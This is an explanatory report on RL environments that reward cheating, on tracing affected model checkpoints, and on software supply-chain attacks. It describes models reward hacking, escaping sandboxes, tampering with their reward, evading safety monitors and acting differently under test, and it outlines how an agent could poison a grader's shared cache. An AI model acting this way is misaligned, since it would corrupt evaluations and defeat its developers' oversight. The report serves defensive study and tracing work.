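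## Training environments that teach cheating, and tracing the models that learned it

If a benchmark image contains its own answer, evaluating a model on it gives a misleading score. Training on the same image does more lasting damage, because deleting the answer afterwards doesn't fix the model. Developers therefore have to keep flawed environments out of training and, when one gets through, find every model that learned from it.

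### How a defect gets from an environment into a model

A reinforcement learning environment is software made up of a task description, a container image, tools, network rules and a grader that computes the reward. Like a software package, it has versions, a maintainer and bugs. The most harmful bugs make the grader reward the wrong thing.

Anthropic has found that two kinds of flawed environment contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour: those in which a model can cheat, and those it can't solve any other way. The arithmetic of group training shows why impossible tasks are so harmful. Suppose version 3 of the invented spreadsheet task needs a file that the sandbox can't open, but someone has left a copy of the answer in the package store. Honest attempts always fail, and a group of eight failures teaches the model nothing, so it learns only from groups in which at least one attempt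 finds the leftover answer. If each attempt has a probability *p* of finding it, the share of such groups is

1 − (1 − *p*)^8.

With *p* at 1%, about 8% of groups contain a cheat. Training on any of these groups makes the model more likely to cheat, and no group makes it less likely to. When *p* reaches 10%, 57% of groups contain a cheat, so cheating increases faster as it becomes more common. If the model could also solve the task honestly, honest attempts would earn the same reward and the pressure to cheat would be weaker.

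Cheating can start at a very low rate. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the tests that Anthropic published for its Mythos Preview model, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. When it succeeded, it downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. A manual check of a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed this.

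The model may learn something broader than the original trick. Training on version 3 could teach it to check the package store when a spreadsheet task goes badly, which would do little harm elsewhere. Or it could teach the model to work out what the grader rewards and to do that by any available means. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. Training checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of several leading models already reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. If a developer fixes the spreadsheet task and retests the model on it, the trick could disappear while the general tendency remains.

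### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their prompts, and the model had learned from them to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

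A rollback is the most dependable way to remove a learned habit, because the earlier weights never had it. But it also discards everything useful that the model has learned since, so more is lost the longer the problem goes unnoticed. In this case the symptom was visible in the model's own text. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training.

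Anthropic responded to the Sonnet 3.7 problem by building monitoring tools, which grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A human had to decide on each flagged environment, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments.

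In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Its engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that environments and rewards must follow an agreed specification, while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before entering another training run. In supply chain terms, this is promotion, in which an environment moves from development into training only after passing defined checks.

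During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities to cheat. The monitors missed some flawed environments. They flagged others, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A mistaken dismissal is worse here than in ordinary code review, where a later fix replaces the bad code, because fixing an environment doesn't undo the training already done in it.

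After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. It already had a similar classifier that blocks such attempts during evaluations, but it had to modify the design for training. If a model lost reward whenever the classifier caught it, training could teach the model to avoid detection rather than to stay inside the sandbox. As of August 31, some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

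Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more serious incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred. But its account of the freeze doesn't list which models trained on which flawed environments, so outsiders can't check whether Mythos 5, which published the malicious package in July, trained on more of them than other models did.

### An experiment with 80 flawed environments

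To find out what a model would become without these checks, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model (one from the same tier as its large Opus models) on 80 real reinforcement learning environments with known flaws. In each environment, either monitors had caught a model cheating during a real training run, or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

Anthropic then tested the model in a range of evaluations. Some were simulations that borrowed details from the OpenAI incident and from the British AI Security Institute's test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. A second language model simulated the computer by generating a plausible reply to each command the agent issued, so the agent could attempt an attack without a real network.

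The trained model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. It tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack the developer's simulated infrastructure and that of simulated outside companies. In other tests, it would tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

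Anthropic reran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree, though that wording allows for some misconduct. The August summary gives no rates for this comparison and leaves the details to a longer companion post.

The comparison with the version of the model from before the extra training is the most informative part, because it shows that the training changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't fully isolate the cause. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may make a model more persistent even if it never cheats, and persistence alone could lead to more sandbox escapes. A better control would be a second copy of the model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

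The experiment also used an unusually high proportion of flawed environments. Every environment had a known opportunity to cheat, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, partly for other reasons. If 10% of the environments were flawed, the effect could be about a tenth as large, much smaller if the other environments counteract the habit of cheating, or larger if training runs for much longer. Anthropic found evidence that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking, so the rest of the mixture matters too.

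Simulation adds uncertainty to the results, because a language model that imitates a computer may let an attack succeed too easily or give replies no real machine would give. An agent that notices may treat the exercise as a game, much as Mythos 5 reasoned that it must be in a simulation when it was on the real internet. These problems affect the absolute amount of misconduct more than the comparison between models, since all the models faced the same simulations. But a model trained to look for what graders want might also recognise a simulated test more quickly and behave differently as a result.

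Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training *can* make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task. The experiment supports that conclusion and makes OpenAI's explanation of its own incident more credible, since OpenAI had found cheating and probing increasing in the relevant training runs. The experiment doesn't show that flawed environments caused either company's incidents, and Anthropic explicitly says that it doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause.

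### One more checkpoint

Once a developer suspects that a model has learned something dangerous, it has to find all the copies and descendants of that model. OpenAI had to do this in July. OpenAI says that by July 23 it had shut down all workloads involving the family of its internal research model and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for that model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which it describes as low-traffic.

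OpenAI doesn't explain why it took six more days to find this checkpoint. Research teams save many checkpoints during a training run, copy them between machines and start side experiments from them. A checkpoint that receives few requests is easy to overlook if the search begins with the busiest services. A complete list of the family's checkpoints, with the location of each copy, would have let OpenAI find this one regardless of its traffic.

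OpenAI then quarantined the model family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which means encrypting them with new keys so that the old ones no longer give access. This was a sensible precaution because agents had reached OpenAI's credential service on July 19.

It isn't always obvious which models belong in such a quarantine. The model behind the July 19 takeover of the package store was related to OpenAI's Astra but had different post-training. If a habit came from a training stage before the two diverged, both models would have been exposed to it, but Astra wouldn't have inherited a habit from an environment used only in the other model's post-training. An investigator therefore needs to know where related models branched and what each learned before and after that point.

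*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with Fable adding safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anything the model learned from a flawed environment is present in both, so product names aren't enough to trace it.

### Five checkpoints and one bad environment

A lineage record holds this information. For every checkpoint, it lists the weights from which training started, the environment versions used and any other training data, including text written by other models. Suppose a developer discovers that version 3 of the spreadsheet task rewarded cheating. Version 2 was sound, and version 4 fixed the flaw. The developer has five checkpoints:

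| Checkpoint | Started from | Version of the spreadsheet task | Text from other models | Exposed to version 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing | None | None | No |
| C2 | C1 | 2 | None | No |
| C3 | C2 | 3 | None | Directly |
| C4 | C3 | 4 | None | Through C3's weights |
| C5 | C2 | 4 | Transcripts by C4 | Through C4's transcripts |

A search of the training logs for version 3 finds only C3. To find the others, the developer follows the links between checkpoints. Let *E*(*m*) be the set of environment versions on which checkpoint *m* trained, and *P*(*m*) the set of checkpoints that supplied its starting weights or its training text. The search starts with the checkpoints that used the bad version *v*,

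*S*₀ = {*m* : *v* ∈ *E*(*m*)},

and repeatedly adds any checkpoint that drew on one already in the set:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ {*m* : *P*(*m*) ∩ *S*ₖ ≠ ∅}.

Here *S*₀ contains C3. The first round adds C4, the second adds C5, and the third adds nothing, so the search ends. C4 and C5 both trained on the repaired task, and the only weights C5 shares with C3 are those they both got from C2. A developer who looked only at the current version of the environment would have cleared C4 and C5.

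The graph also shows that C2 is the last checkpoint on this branch with no exposure, so the developer can restart training from it on version 4, much as Anthropic did in February.

One missing entry can hide several models. If nobody recorded that C4 started from C3, the search stops after C3, and both C4 and C5 appear clean. The training system should write the entry automatically and block any checkpoint from being saved without it. It should also identify environments by digest, because the "latest version" of a task can change during a run. A freeze like Anthropic's simplifies the record because each environment keeps one version throughout.

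OpenAI's incident shows a gap in even a careful version of this record. OpenAI's research model could read messages that agents had left in the package store since May. The environment's code and image could have stayed the same while the store filled up with answers and credentials, so two checkpoints with identical lineage entries might have learned quite different things. The record therefore also has to list every shared service a run could reach and, ideally, include a snapshot of its contents. If each run gets its own store, filled from a fixed list of packages, the digest of that list is enough to record what the store held at the start.

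The graph shows only which models could have learned to cheat. C3 may have trained on version 3 without finding the leftover answer, and the transcripts that C5 learned from may contain nothing suspicious. Quarantining everything the search returns could mean discarding months of good work, so the developer also needs a way to test whether each model learned to cheat.

### Signing a model and listing its ingredients

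Software engineers already have two tools that could carry some of this information, and one is the signature. OpenSSF Model Signing is a specification for signing AI models, maintained by an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A large model usually consists of many files, including several files of weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. The signing tool computes a digest of every file, lists the digests in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file next to the model.

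A recipient recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If anyone has changed, removed or swapped a file, the check fails. The signer can use an ordinary private key, a certificate or Sigstore, which is a public service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email account or a build system. In March 2025, NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

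The other tool is the bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. Companies already use these lists to find which of their programs contain a vulnerable package. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for machine learning in 2023 and 2024 respectively. A machine-learning bill of materials can record a model's architecture, its training datasets and the models it descends from. Both formats focus on datasets, but a developer can also list each environment version as a component, with its digest. The lineage table above is essentially five short bills of materials joined together.

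Hugging Face keeps a partial record of this kind for public models. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model can name its base model, and the site uses these entries to draw a family tree. The tree depends on what uploaders choose to enter, and it doesn't list training environments.

These tools would have helped OpenAI in different ways. The digests in a signed manifest let an operator search all its storage for exact copies of a quarantined checkpoint, whatever the files are named. Finding derivatives requires the bill of materials, because even one further training step changes the weights and therefore the digest. An operator could also configure its machines to run only checkpoints on a signed list of approved models. Removing a family from that list would stop every member of it, including a low-traffic one that nobody remembered, provided the machines check the list regularly and someone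 stops the copies already running.

But neither tool detects a learned habit. Suppose the developer signs C3 as soon as training ends. The valid signature proves that these are exactly the weights the training run produced, so C3 passes the check even if it learned to cheat by searching the package store. If the developer then trains the habit away, the weights change, and the repaired model fails the check until someone signs it again. Converting the weights to a more compact number format also breaks the signature, although the converted model may behave almost identically.

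The bill of materials helps more, since it can show that C3 trained on version 3, but it is useful only once someone knows that version 3 was flawed. In February, Anthropic discovered its problem from what the model wrote. A complete list of digests would have helped only with the next step, finding the environments responsible.

### Weakened sandboxes as a behavioural test

Developers therefore have to test what the model does. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as the July incidents showed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that has no permitted solution.

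Late in 2026, Anthropic also published results from sandboxes that it had deliberately weakened. Its newest model, Mythos 5.2, released in November, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's test of this kind in detail. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a faulty sandbox and places something outside that would help, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, counts 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The prompts may create urgency or ask the agent to search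 for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the faulty one, so an agent that escapes still can't reach a real system.

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic counts as misaligned. Mythos 5 did the last of these in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3.1% and 39%, which appear to include any use of outside files or credentials.

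The newest models still reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They explore almost as readily as expected of a capable agent looking for a missing file, but they usually stop before using what they find. This is only partly reassuring for an operator with a shared package store, because an agent can affect other runs without using any outside file or credential, as happened with OpenAI's July message board.

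Anthropic thinks that training on examples and environments that reward staying within limits may have contributed to these improvements, but it hasn't fully worked out why the newer models do better. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but many other things changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could learn more by removing the new environments from one training run and repeating the test.

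The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from a general behavioural audit, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

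A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose awareness completely prevents misconduct in a share *a* of runs and has no effect in the rest. If the measured rate is *r*, the rate without awareness would be

*r* / (1 − *a*).

With *r* at 3.1% and *a* at 43%, this gives 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. For the true rate to be 39%, awareness would have to suppress misconduct in about 92% of runs. Nobody can rule that out from the published figures, because the 43% comes from different scenarios. A sandbox with an obvious hole and a useful password just outside may look more like a test than most scenarios do. Still, awareness could account for the whole improvement only if it were much more common or more influential here than in the general audit.

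There is less evidence from outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic disclosed that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, and rated the incident as low severity. One observation can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the behaviour also occurs outside scenarios that Anthropic designed to provoke it.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested simple precautions. One was a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and added a check that reviews each command before it runs. 杨 reports that with all of these precautions in place, the misaligned rate was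 0% for five of the models tested and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the results aren't estimates of risk in real use and that the precautions don't replace a properly configured sandbox.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, describes Siren as a check that every new Claude model must pass before release. O’Rahilly and Kaviani describe a looser arrangement, in which Anthropic runs Siren before deployment to identify concerning behaviour and decide what to address. A test run only before release comes too late to protect the developer's own systems, because both models behind OpenAI's July message board were running inside the company, and one was never meant for release.

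A developer with a lineage record could use such a test much earlier. In the five-checkpoint example, the developer would run the weakened-sandbox scenarios on C2, which wasn't exposed to version 3, on C3, which trained on it, and on C4 and C5, which were exposed only indirectly, through C3's weights and C4's transcripts respectively. If C3 uses outside credentials in 20% of scenarios and C2 in 2%, the developer has good reason to suspect version 3 and to keep C3 in quarantine. If C5 scores the same as C2, it probably didn't learn the behavior from the transcripts, although a small difference would be hard to detect. A standard comparison needs nearly 4,000 scenarios per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3%.

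## Attacks on software build systems and what provenance revealed

Anyone can propose a change to a public open-source project by opening a pull request, and automated checks often run the proposed code before a person has read it. These checks routinely run on the same service as the release job, which packages and publishes approved code. AI developers face a similar problem when an agent's sandbox and a trusted grader share a store. Between 2024 and 2026, attackers repeatedly crossed from the untrusted side of software build systems to the trusted side, and the victims' postmortems show where signatures and provenance helped.

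### How trusted publishing and Sigstore work

Release jobs traditionally log in to a registry with an API token, a kind of password that stays valid for months or years. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's name. Trusted publishing replaces the token with proof of which job is making the request. PyPI introduced this method in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

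Suppose the developers of tabfix, the invented library, publish it on PyPI from GitHub:

1. They tell PyPI once that only the release workflow in their repository may publish tabfix. (A workflow is a script of automated jobs.)
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository, the workflow and the commit. The token soon expires.
3. PyPI compares the token with the registration. If they match, it returns an upload credential that also soon expires.
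4. The job creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore, the public signing service. Sigstore returns a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the tabfix workflow.
5. The job signs an attestation containing the package's digest and discards the private key. A public log records the signature and the time.
6. A user who downloads tabfix can check that the digest matches, that the certificate names the right workflow, and that the log entry dates from when the certificate was valid.

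Datadog Security Labs considers the main advantage of trusted publishing to be that it needs no long-lived token, so there is no stored secret to leak. Sigstore similarly lets developers sign without a long-lived key. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with GitHub's standard publishing tool get attestations automatically.

The procedure shows which job published a package. But if an attacker's code is running inside that job when GitHub issues the token, the attacker can get the same certificate as the developers.

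### A shared cache at Ultralytics

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics' popular Python library for computer vision. The project built its releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, which caches downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attackers targeted this cache. The release job used the cached files, so the malicious code entered the package during the build.

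The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The maintainers then released a fix, but it contained the same malware because the attackers still had access to the build environment.

Trail of Bits, a security company that helped develop PyPI's attestations, had announced them only three weeks earlier in *Attestations* (2024). Ultralytics used trusted publishing, so its first two malicious releases carried valid attestations. Investigators could tell from these that the real workflow had published the packages, which ruled out a stolen API token. The malware had to be in the source code or added during the build.

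William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, quoted by the security company Socket, pointed out that the Ultralytics workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. He was correcting Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, who had said the attack bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. The attestations' timestamps and source references helped corroborate the theory that the cache was the cause.

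On December 7, the attackers published two more versions using an old API token that the workflow could still read, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. A user who required an attestation from the right workflow would have rejected this second pair of releases but accepted the first.

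### Stolen tokens at Nx and the Shai-Hulud worm

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects. One of its automated checks examined pull request titles, and a flaw in that check let an outsider take it over. According to the advisory text in OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), the maintainers at first didn't see how this could expose any secrets, because the check had none. But the check could write to the repository, and the attackers used that permission to get the npm token the project used to publish its packages. They released malicious versions on August 26, 2025. The maintainers had already removed the faulty check from their main branch, but an old branch still contained it.

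The malicious Nx packages lacked the provenance that Nx's genuine releases carried. Nx says this let its team tell that the packages hadn't come from its own build system, and the team worked backwards from the leaked token. The missing provenance helped the investigation but didn't protect users during the attack, because npm still accepted uploads made with only a token.

The malware in the Nx packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm the following month, automatically used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of each victim's packages. *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) attributes more than 500 compromised packages to three attacks, starting with Nx.

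Whether such a worm dies out depends on how many new publishing accounts each infected account leads to. If the average is *R*, the total after *k* rounds is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵏ.

Five rounds reach 364 accounts if *R* is 3, but the total never exceeds 2 if *R* is 0.5. Trusted publishing lowers *R* because a developer's machine no longer holds a token that can publish packages. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub announced that npm would abolish its oldest type of token, shorten the lifetime of others and push projects towards trusted publishing.

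### From a vulnerability scanner to an AI data supplier

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. Its build pipeline ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and always downloaded the newest version without checking a digest. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, which ran in LiteLLM's pipeline and stole the credentials there. On March 24, 2026, the attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Trivy didn't need the publishing credentials, but it ran in an environment where it could read them.

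PyPI quarantined the releases after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute. That implies roughly 258,000 installations during the attack, so about 46% fetched the newest version and the rest were pinned to an older one.

LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so the absence of attestations wasn't a warning sign. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, by the Python developer Brett Cannon, explains how a missing attestation could become a warning sign in future. Python's new lock file format can record each package's attestation data. If a project has always published through one workflow and a new release has no attestation, a developer can see the change when updating the lock file.

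One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have exposed details of how these companies train their models. This could happen even if they never installed the malicious package, because Mercor, a supplier two steps removed from Trivy, held information about their training.

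The Mercor reports describe stolen data, not altered data. But an attacker who can change a supplier's files before the supplier signs them could corrupt a training set, and it would still pass every signature check.

A week after the LiteLLM attack, malware reached OpenAI's release pipeline through Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads. SecurityWeek reports that attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. On March 31, one of them ran in the workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex. The workflow had access to the signing certificate, which the attackers could have used to make their own software look like OpenAI's.

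OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, partly because of when each was present in the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed a misconfigured workflow, which identified a component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit and set no minimum age for new packages.

### Valid provenance on TanStack's malicious packages

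In the Nx attack and the second Ultralytics attack, missing attestations exposed the malicious releases. Six weeks after the Axios attack, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. These versions had valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs the attack almost to the minute.

On the morning of May 11, 2026, an attacker from outside the TanStack project opened a pull request. One of the project's automated checks measured how the proposed change affected the size of the software, which required running the attacker's code. The code placed altered files in TanStack's build cache under the name that the release workflow would later look up. Two minutes after the check saved the cache, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, so anyone who looked at the request afterwards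 would have seen no changes.

The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. That evening, a maintainer approved an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the files, and the malicious code in them obtained the job's identity token and used it to publish packages directly to npm. A second approved fix led to another round of publishing six minutes later.

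TanStack had tried to separate the two sides by labelling the size check's job untrusted and limiting it to reading the repository. But GitHub Actions saves cache files with a separate internal credential that this limit doesn't affect, and pull requests of this kind share a cache with the main branch. OpenAI's July rebuild had a similar gap, because agents could still write to the package store without the shared credential.

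Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) confirms that the malicious packages had valid provenance attestations and that standard integrity checks would not have flagged them. The attestations correctly identified TanStack's release workflow as the source of the packages, but they did not show that the malware had bypassed the workflow's publishing step, which never ran because the tests had failed. Both release runs failed within seconds of publishing packages, so a user who accepted only packages from successful runs could have rejected them. This check would not have worked against malware that did not break the tests.

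Lupin & Holmes says its analysis tool flagged the whole chain 25 days earlier by examining the project's workflows, in which a job that ran outsiders' code shared a cache with a job that could publish. An AI developer could look for the same pattern by listing every job that runs an agent's code, every store those jobs can write to, and every trusted job that reads from those stores.

An attacker can also get valid provenance by taking over a developer's account. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that provenance would not have exposed the Axios attacker, who was acting as the real maintainer. Whether provenance exposes such an attacker depends on which accounts they control. An attacker with only an npm account could upload a package but couldn't get an attestation from the project's GitHub workflow, while one with a GitHub account that can start the workflow could do both. getcommit.dev's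 *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* describes a June 1 attack in which someone used a compromised GitHub account to republish 32 Red Hat packages with malware and valid attestations.

The table shows where each attack got into the publishing process.

| Attack | What the two sides shared | Where the attack got in | Attestations on the malicious releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 4–5, 2024 | A build cache | During the build, before signing | Valid |
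| Ultralytics, December 7, 2024 | A workflow that could read an old API token | Around trusted publishing, using the token | Missing |
| Nx, August 2025 | Write access to the repository | Around the normal release workflow, using a stolen token | Missing |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A pipeline containing both the scanner and publishing credentials | Direct upload with stolen credentials | None, but the project wasn't using trusted publishing |
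| TanStack, May 2026 | A build cache | Inside the release job, before it requested its identity token | Valid |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | A GitHub account that could start the release pipeline | Before the build | Valid |

The TanStack malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. Mac users had to update their apps a second time, five weeks after the first required update.

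OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company was still rolling out the protections it had chosen after the Axios attack. These included a minimum age for packages and software to validate the provenance of new ones. The two devices didn't have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. A provenance check alone would probably have accepted the packages. A minimum age of a day would probably have blocked them, because an outside researcher reported the malware to TanStack about 20 minutes after its publication.

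TanStack itself criticizes trusted publishing because nobody reviews each release. Once a project has registered a workflow, any code running in it can obtain permission to publish. Staged publishing on npm adds a review by holding a release until a maintainer approves it. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a staged package only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

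A maintainer who saw 84 unplanned releases awaiting approval would probably have refused them. Approval is less useful when the attacker alters a release that the maintainers already intend to publish. Ultralytics' maintainers wanted to release their fix as quickly as possible, so they would presumably have approved the release, which also contained malware.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

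PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included an attestation and over 20% came through trusted publishing, which more than 50,000 projects used. The share of packages with attestations is much smaller. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined PyPI, npm and the main registries for Ruby and Rust, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation for their latest release.

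These figures are compatible because projects that publish often account for more of the total uploads. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports that in each of three samples from npm, just three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of the releases.

Most users never check the attestations that do exist. npm can verify them, but this takes a separate command after installation, according to *Are we attested yet?*, a site that tracks adoption. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard for attestations on PyPI, makes no recommendation about whether installers such as pip should verify them. Neither npm nor pip requires a valid attestation by default.

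An AI developer that refused every package without an attestation would therefore block most packages in the public registries. Comparing each new release's attestation with those of earlier releases is more practical, and would have stopped the second Ultralytics attack and the Nx attack. It would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because LiteLLM had no earlier attestations to compare, or the three attacks whose releases had valid attestations.

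A package mirror has to pass on attestations as well as packages. Pulp, an open-source mirror, can copy attestations from PyPI, but only if the operator requests this when setting up the copy. If a company's mirror omits them, a sandbox behind it can't tell whether a release never had an attestation or the mirror didn't copy it. Attestations also contain no information about the mirror itself. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that npm's and PyPI's attestations identify who built a package but not which registry delivered it. This omission matters for attacks such as dependency confusion.

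### From pull requests to agents' runs

TanStack's mistake would be easy to repeat in an evaluation. An agent working on `sheet-task` resembles an outside contributor, and the grader resembles the release job. Suppose the grader runs in its own clean sandbox but installs tabfix from a cache that the agent can write to. If the agent puts an altered tabfix there that makes every test pass, the grader will install it, run the tests and sign a perfect score, and the signature will be valid because the grader did produce that score.

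The same remedies also apply to AI graders. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when building releases, and a grader can likewise use a store that no agent can write to. A developer can pin the versions of the grader's tools, which LiteLLM didn't do for its scanner, and keep signing keys out of any job that runs code from an agent. Deleting the agent's sandbox isn't enough, because anything the agent wrote to a shared cache stays there, just as TanStack's cache stayed poisoned after the pull request was closed.

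However, an open-source project can reject a pull request and keep its code out of the release job, while a grader has to examine every agent's work, including the work of agents that cheat. In training, the resulting reward then affects the model's weights. A developer can limit this influence by passing on only the files the agent was asked to change, but can't remove it without ending the training.

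People can also review each pull request before its code runs, but they can't approve every agent run on a platform that starts millions of sandboxes a day. Another of TanStack's checks required a maintainer's approval before running a new contributor's code, and it never ran the malicious code because nobody gave that approval.

The number of attempts also changes the risk. If one pull request in 100,000 contained an attack, a project that received 1,000 a year would average one attack per century. At the same rate, a platform with 3 million runs a day would average 30 attacks a day.

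Public packages also have many independent observers. Users noticed that the malicious Ultralytics release was overloading their processors, 13 people reported LiteLLM to PyPI, and an outside researcher alerted TanStack. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's internal package store, so the company's own staff and monitoring systems have to find an altered file there.

Human attackers learn from one another. A researcher described this kind of cache attack in May 2024, seven months before the Ultralytics attack and two years before the TanStack attack, and TanStack's attacker copied part of the code from an earlier attack. But each new attacker had to find the technique and decide to use it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a trick that earns one run a high score can pass to every later run through the model's weights.

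## Applying SLSA and in-toto to an evaluation run

Evaluation runs and software builds both take inputs, run code that the operator has no reason to trust, and produce a file that other people rely on, such as a test score or a package. Three public specifications protect different parts of the software process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the service that builds a package, in-toto covers the steps before and after the build, and The Update Framework (TUF) covers delivery to the user.

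### The attacks each specification assumes

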